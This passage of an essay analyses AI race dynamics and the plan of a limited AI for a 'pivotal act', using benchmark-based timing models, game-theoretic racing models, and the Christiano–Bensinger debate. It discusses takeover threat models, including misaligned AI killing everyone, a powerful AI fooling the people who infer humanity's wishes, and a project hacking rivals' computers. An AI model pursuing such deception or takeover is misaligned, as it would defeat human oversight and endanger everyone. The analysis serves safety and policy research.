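Following the minimality principle can shorten *f*. A project that only wants to design molecular machines doesn't have to wait until its AI can also run a company, and it can use all its compute for the skills it needs. But the principle can lengthen *m*. Filtering the training data means training a new model from scratch instead of adapting an existing one. The project also has to label the unwanted data, specify its task precisely, test what the AI can still do, and find people to do the work the AI can't.

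If *m* includes alignment work, minimality may shorten that part. Bensinger compares a limited AI with one that pursues what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly, a goal Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. Bensinger thinks building the second kind within a few months or years of the first AGI is unrealistic. He calls the limited AI a gamble too, but one that could work even if its makers had only a year or two. He also thinks a 95% correct limited AI would be much less likely to cause enormous suffering than a 95% correct attempt at coherent extrapolated volition.

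Another alignment researcher doubted that the limited task is easier. The researcher argued that what an agent wants may have a fairly short mathematical description, whereas "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is very complex because of the word "undesirable". Yudkowsky replied that nobody has such a description of humanity's wishes. Developers would have to infer those wishes from people whom a powerful AI could fool, which he thought was much harder than training an AI to accept correction. If he is wrong, a limited goal may save the project little time.

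The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, can provide rough numbers for the model. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If a system's limits make it perform like one that scores 5 points lower, the project has to wait about 4.3 months for another 5 points of progress at that rate.

The table adds three months of testing to this handicap. It assumes that the project starts level with its rivals and improves at the same rate.

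| How far the capability floor lies below dangerous general AI | Time saved by the lower floor | Time spent on limits | Time left for the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4.3 months | 7.3 months | None (3.0 months late) |
| 10 points | 8.6 months | 7.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 15 points | 12.9 months | 7.3 months | 5.6 months |

The time left before rivals finish their AI must be long enough to carry out the pivotal act. A project that finishes designing a brain scanner six weeks before its rivals finish still has to build the scanner and use it in those six weeks.

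Nobody knows how high a system would have to score on this index to carry out a pivotal act. The index is also a poor measure of specialised systems, since an excellent designer of molecular machines might fail most of the benchmarks. The table assumes that a pivotal act requires less capability than the level at which general capability becomes dangerous, but some acts may need more.

A model of competing AI laboratories gives a similar delay for moving compute to work on limits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the period between the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, a laboratory that uses half its compute for capability research gets through this period in 18 months, while one that uses a quarter takes 22.1 months. Halving the research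 share doesn't double the time because the laboratory's total compute keeps growing, so it reaches the later stages with more chips. A project that moved half of its research compute to work on limits would therefore lose about four months. Gan took several inputs from another group's worked example and does not present them as forecasts.

### How much of a lead developers have

In Yudkowsky's best case, the first few developers have three months to two years before too many others have AGI. No one can measure this interval directly, because people disagree about which system would count as an AGI, but current gaps between developers offer some basis for comparison.

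One such gap is between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It matters because a few companies can agree to hold back a dangerous system only while no one else has it. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If this applies to Epoch's index, the real lag could be closer to eight months.

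Converting points into months is also imprecise. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to an average gap of 8 points, but 8 points is almost seven months of progress at the usual rate. The figures can differ because progress comes in jumps. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, but by April the best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, was 7.6 points ahead of Kimi, or about six and a half months of progress at the usual rate.

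The leading closed models replace one another even faster. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch's index changed 17 times after February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for just over three months, the longest since GPT-4.

Seven weeks is only a rough guide to a company's lead, because a company can overtake its own model. In Epoch's data, OpenAI held first place from December 2025 to June 2026 with four different models. But a company can also hold first place for months while only slightly ahead. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June, it scored 0.8 points more than OpenAI's best model, which is about three weeks of progress and well within the uncertainty of the scores. With a 5-point handicap, Fable 5 would have performed about as well as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released five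 weeks later.

| Estimate of the time available | Length | Left after a 5-point handicap |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's best case, upper end | 24 months | 19.7 months |
| Open models' lag in cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 1.7–2.7 months |
| Open models' average lag | 4 months | None |
| Yudkowsky's best case, lower end | 3 months | None |
| Median time that a model stays in first place | About 7 weeks | None |

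The table is based on the assumption that the limited system needs as much general capability as rival systems. If it needs less, the project would have more time. Laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models, so the real leads could be longer or shorter than these. But with leads like the present ones, a project could not rely on its head start alone. It would also need a system that required much less general capability, limits that added much less delay, or rivals who agreed to wait.

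### Why a short lead leads to less safety work

A project that is running out of time can shorten *m* by skipping safety work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described this temptation as a game:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
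3. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. With probability *s*, the winner's AI works. This is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

The number *e* measures enmity on a scale from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means that skill matters more to winning than risk-taking does.

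The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

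*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if this is larger than 1

With maximum enmity and *μ* = 2, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams choose 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%.

Teams that know more take more risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. The leader is therefore less safe when a rival is close behind. The table gives the risk of disaster for *μ* = 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

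| Teams and enmity | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% for two teams to 4.0% for five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

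Some people want laboratories to publish how capable their systems are. Such reports help governments, but they can also speed up a race by showing the leader how close its rivals are. Gan finds that sharing research findings can slow a race if it goes far enough. In his model, if every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead, so all would slow down to the pace they would choose together. He notes that real publication falls short of this because laboratories delay their releases and keep some research private.

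Armstrong and his colleagues assume that the first AI decides everything and that the winner always builds the same kind of system. A project that follows the minimality principle tries to win with a weaker system, which can be added to the model as a bonus for its shorter task. If everyone knows everyone's capability, *e* is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. If a shorter task puts it another 0.4 ahead, it can choose 0.7. A low capability floor therefore helps a project most when it spends the saved time on safety.

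People in experiments also take risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players to develop unsafely in a two-player game. Unsafe actions paid more and brought a player closer to the finish, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. A laboratory's managers have more time to think than players in a game, but they also have much more to lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival country.

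This means that *r* can shrink while a careful project is under way. If rivals learn that the project is close to finishing, they may drop precautions to catch up, and the project may lose the months it had set aside for testing the system's limits.

### Acting among strong general systems

A project that finishes after the first general systems are built might still succeed if those systems don't immediately cause a catastrophe. Christiano expects a world with many powerful AIs, and he wants researchers to prepare for it by aiming for aligned AI that is as good as unaligned AI at everything important. Such systems would run factories, write software, manage militaries, enforce agreements between laboratories and help with alignment research. People who used them could compete with a smaller group that used unaligned AI without restraint. He thinks this is a better research goal than an AI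 that can build nanotechnology safely.

Bensinger replied that equal capability is not enough when attackers have the advantage. He thought that even if developers could, five years after the invention of AGI, align systems exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, they would have to use the aligned systems for a pivotal act immediately, or someone's misaligned system would find a way to kill everyone.

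A small calculation shows what they disagree about. Let *d* be the share of the world's resources that the defenders control, and *c* how productive their aligned AI is compared with unaligned AI. If stopping one unit of attack takes *k* units of defence, the defenders hold out when

*cd*/(1 − *d*) > *k*

With 95% of the resources and equally productive AI, the defenders can hold out as long as defence takes less than 19 times the resources of attack. If their safety measures halve their AI's productivity, the limit falls to 9.5. Christiano wants to keep *c*, the relative productivity of their AI, close to 1. Bensinger worries that *k*, the ratio of resources needed for defence to those needed for attack, could be in the thousands, for example if a single engineered disease could kill everyone. No realistic value of *c* would then be high enough.

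Christiano doesn't treat *k* as fixed, because he expects states to strengthen their defences as the danger grows. He thinks they will eventually need stronger general agreements and perhaps a world government. He compares misaligned AIs that haven't found a way to kill everyone to terrorists who haven't found one either, and he sees the danger as growing gradually. He measures time by how much thinking gets done, so five calendar years after the first transformative AI might count as thousands of ordinary years. He sees little use in planning a single act for that time now.

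He also objected that people at MIRI assume, without ever having argued for it, that a strong world government is more likely to come from an AI laboratory taking over the world than from gradual political change.

One reader traced much of the disagreement to whether a single AI could quickly become far more powerful than everything else. If it could, aligned systems that do well in many industries won't help unless they can prevent that or grow just as fast while staying aligned. Another reader saw a reason to plan for a pivotal act even if Christiano is probably right. If competitive alignment works, the world may do fairly well anyway, so people might make more difference by preparing for the case where it doesn't.

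A participant in the same discussion pointed out that if slightly weaker AIs have already shaped the world by the time of a late pivotal act, they will have taken the easy opportunities. A limited AI that could have surprised everyone in a world of humans might then have nothing left that it can do.

This may already be happening in computer security. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had already been using the model to find and repair flaws. A project that planned to stop its rivals by breaking into their computers would find fewer of these flaws if it waited another year, although AI-written software may introduce new ones.

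Delay should do less harm to pivotal acts that involve inventing something. If a weaker AI has already solved half the problems of scanning a brain, the project has less left to do. Uploaded researchers would also need little calendar time, since at 10,000 times normal speed each would do 833 years of work in a month. They would still depend on people outside to protect their computers during that month and to use their discoveries to stop rivals.

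The timing condition is therefore too strict for some acts. An act that has to overpower opponents must come before they have strong AI of their own, but an act that produces knowledge can come later if the world survives long enough to use that knowledge.

### Whether anyone would pay for a limited system

Companies with no interest in pivotal acts might still build limited systems because customers prefer them, as Drexler expects. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argues that people can get everything they want from AI through many separate services, each with a bounded task. One of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could do as much as an AGI without containing a general agent. He argues that AGI agents would add no compelling value, and that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Human oversight would not have to slow development,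 because people could guide and monitor the research without approving each step.

A pivotal project could then buy finished services for many parts of its work instead of developing them, so *f* would fall. But its rivals could buy the same services, and Drexler accepts that these services would make it easier to build dangerous agents.

The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that AI agents will outcompete tools, which only give people information or advice. Agents are faster because they don't have to wait for a person. If an AI needs one second to choose an action and a person needs five minutes to approve it, the same AI working alone is about 300 times as fast. He also expects agents to learn better, because they can choose which experiments to run, which data to collect and which calculations are worth the time. A company that sells a tool therefore has a constant incentive to turn it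 into an agent.

The market has moved in the direction Gwern expected, since the leading companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. But these agents also show that Drexler's services can coexist with Gwern's agents. A coding agent may call separate programs to search a database or predict a protein's structure, and only the agent that coordinates them needs broad ability. In a pivotal project, people could coordinate the programs instead. This would be slower, especially in work that requires many quick decisions, such as directing machines in the open world.

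A more recent argument for limited systems is about performance. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that researchers should stop aiming for AGI, because even human intelligence is not general. People are good at what they evolved to do and bad at much else. The best human chess player loses easily to a program that is no longer particularly difficult to write.

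Goldfeder and colleagues give several reasons why specialised systems should outperform general ones. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no single learning method is best for every problem, so a method has to fit its target. A system with limited resources also has to divide them among everything it learns. Learning related tasks together can improve performance on each, but unrelated tasks may compete for the same parts of a network and make it worse at all of them, which researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold as a system that succeeded by concentrating on one problem. They expect an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry to be worse at folding proteins than a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts internally.

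One possible objection is the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computation tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this observation. They think developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but that the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

If they are right, a specialised project could reach its floor sooner than a general laboratory with the same compute. However, the "no free lunch" theorem covers all possible problems, including an enormous number that no one would want to solve. Real sciences share mathematics, programming and experimental method, so learning one can help with another. Their best example also had a clearly defined target, but no one can write down in advance everything that inventing a brain scanner involves.

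Their proposed goal also conflicts with the minimality principle. They want AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and they would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Such an AI could start with no knowledge of psychology and become dangerously good at it within days. A project following the principle would need an AI that stays specialised, so slow learning outside its field would be an advantage.

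Even if specialized systems sell well, nobody has much commercial reason to remove abilities from them. A drug company will pay for better protein predictions, but it won't pay extra for a predictor that can't also write its reports. Companies also have little commercial reason to stop at a fixed level of ability. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that small leads make it hard to keep a market advantage without further development. If a company stopped at the minimum ability a pivotal act needs, competitors would soon match its product.

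Aguirre says that companies could capture a large part of the $100 trillion the world economy produces each year by replacing human labour with general AI. He thinks narrower tools could provide the real benefits of AI without AGI, but an employer who buys a tool that doubles a worker's productivity still has to pay the worker. A project to build a minimal AI for a pivotal act would therefore probably need money from governments, donors, or a company willing to use profits from its general systems.

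### What an adequate project would need

Money is only one of the conditions MIRI set for the project that would build the first aligned AGI. To be "operationally adequate", as MIRI put it, the project needed enough resources, strong security, closed research, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good, a heavy emphasis on alignment, and a habit of looking for ways a design could fail, which MIRI calls security mindset.

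Most of these conditions affect the timing model. If a rival steals the weights, the project's lead disappears in a day. If the project publishes the methods that made its AI strong, *r* falls for everyone. Leaders who can't resist pressure may start the AI before its limits are ready, or keep adding abilities after it reaches the floor. Security and closed research also slow the project, because its researchers can't freely discuss problems with outsiders.

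The right people may be harder to find than the money. After MIRI judged that its own alignment research was not producing results fast enough, Bensinger said that MIRI's worst shortage was of people who could generate promising new alignment ideas. It also lacked leaders who understood those ideas well enough to run large projects without much help. An adequate project would need both kinds of people before the last months of the race.

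Developers accepted slower work and fewer customers for safety in 2026. For example, Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra. But both companies built general systems before restricting them. A project that never built a general system would give up much more.

### Rules that could remove the race

A project would not have to sacrifice its lead for safety if all its rivals had to slow down too. In Gan's main scenario, three competing laboratories get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same share of research compute for all of them, at the level best for the group, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. By Gan's formula, they would then be spending less than 0.1% of compute on capability research, so the rule would nearly halt that research.

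The delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime, and each month of research makes every later system less dangerous. Gan's result depends heavily on this assumption. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, for example because that AI can help align its successors. Yudkowsky would reject the second assumption unless the AI was already aligned.

A voluntary promise by one laboratory achieves much less. In Gan's model, the laboratory's rivals slow down only partly, because they can still win the prize by arriving first. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also has a smaller effect. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, instead of the 5% Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%.

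Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. He concludes that it could lower the risk through better safety work but would not slow the race.

Slowing the race helps a limited system only if the rules treat it differently from its rivals. Suppose the rivals need another 28 points on Epoch's index to reach dangerous general capability, which would take two years at the present rate. The limited system can do its job with 5 points less, but its limits lower its score by 5 points, so its project also needs two years of progress, plus three months of testing. It finishes in 27 months, three months after the rivals. If a rule halves everyone's rate of progress, the rivals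 take 48 months and the project takes 51, so it is still three months behind. If the rule slows only the rivals, the project finishes 21 months before them.

Aguirre's proposals would create such a difference. Besides hard caps on compute, he wants tiered rules. Developers of the most capable and dangerous systems would have to guarantee safety and control before building them, while less powerful or more specialised systems would face lighter oversight. His proposed limits on liability for narrower systems would also make those systems cheaper to insure and finance. Governments could start with national rules and later extend them by international agreement.

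The exemption would attract companies that wanted to build something more general. A laboratory could describe a broad model as a chemistry assistant, or train several permitted specialised AIs and connect them. Regulators would have to test the combined system, including the software that connects its parts. They would also have to decide what to do about a project whose specialised AI was designed to stop every other project, because a government that had just ended the race would have little reason to let one laboratory act on its own.

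MIRI has moved from planning such a project to asking for an international halt. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main priorities, because it had lost hope that researchers would find technical solutions in time and the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. It wanted governments to stop progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems much better. Without enough support for that, governments could at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. MIRI thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

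A halt would stop other developers from building a catastrophic AI, as the pivotal act was supposed to do. Humanity would then need a safe way to use the time. Soares warned that regulators might struggle to tell when developers could safely continue, and suggested copying human brains into computers or improving human intelligence instead. He thought these approaches were much less risky and that it would be easier to tell whether they had worked.

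A reader asked MIRI whether it might be better to put more effort into uploading straight away. The last models built before a halt could help with the research, but they might be of little use if the halt came too early, or already dangerous if it came too late. The reader also asked whether developers could aim for superhuman ability in neuroscience alone. Another reader replied that uploading was probably many decades away and dangerous AI only a few years away, so slowing AI down had to come first.

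Yudkowsky's possible exception for biology would let developers build such an AI during a halt. They would have to keep it too narrow to plan or hold a conversation, but they would no longer have to finish it within a rival's seven weeks or four months. If the first version failed a test, they could train a second, which they might not have time to do in a race.
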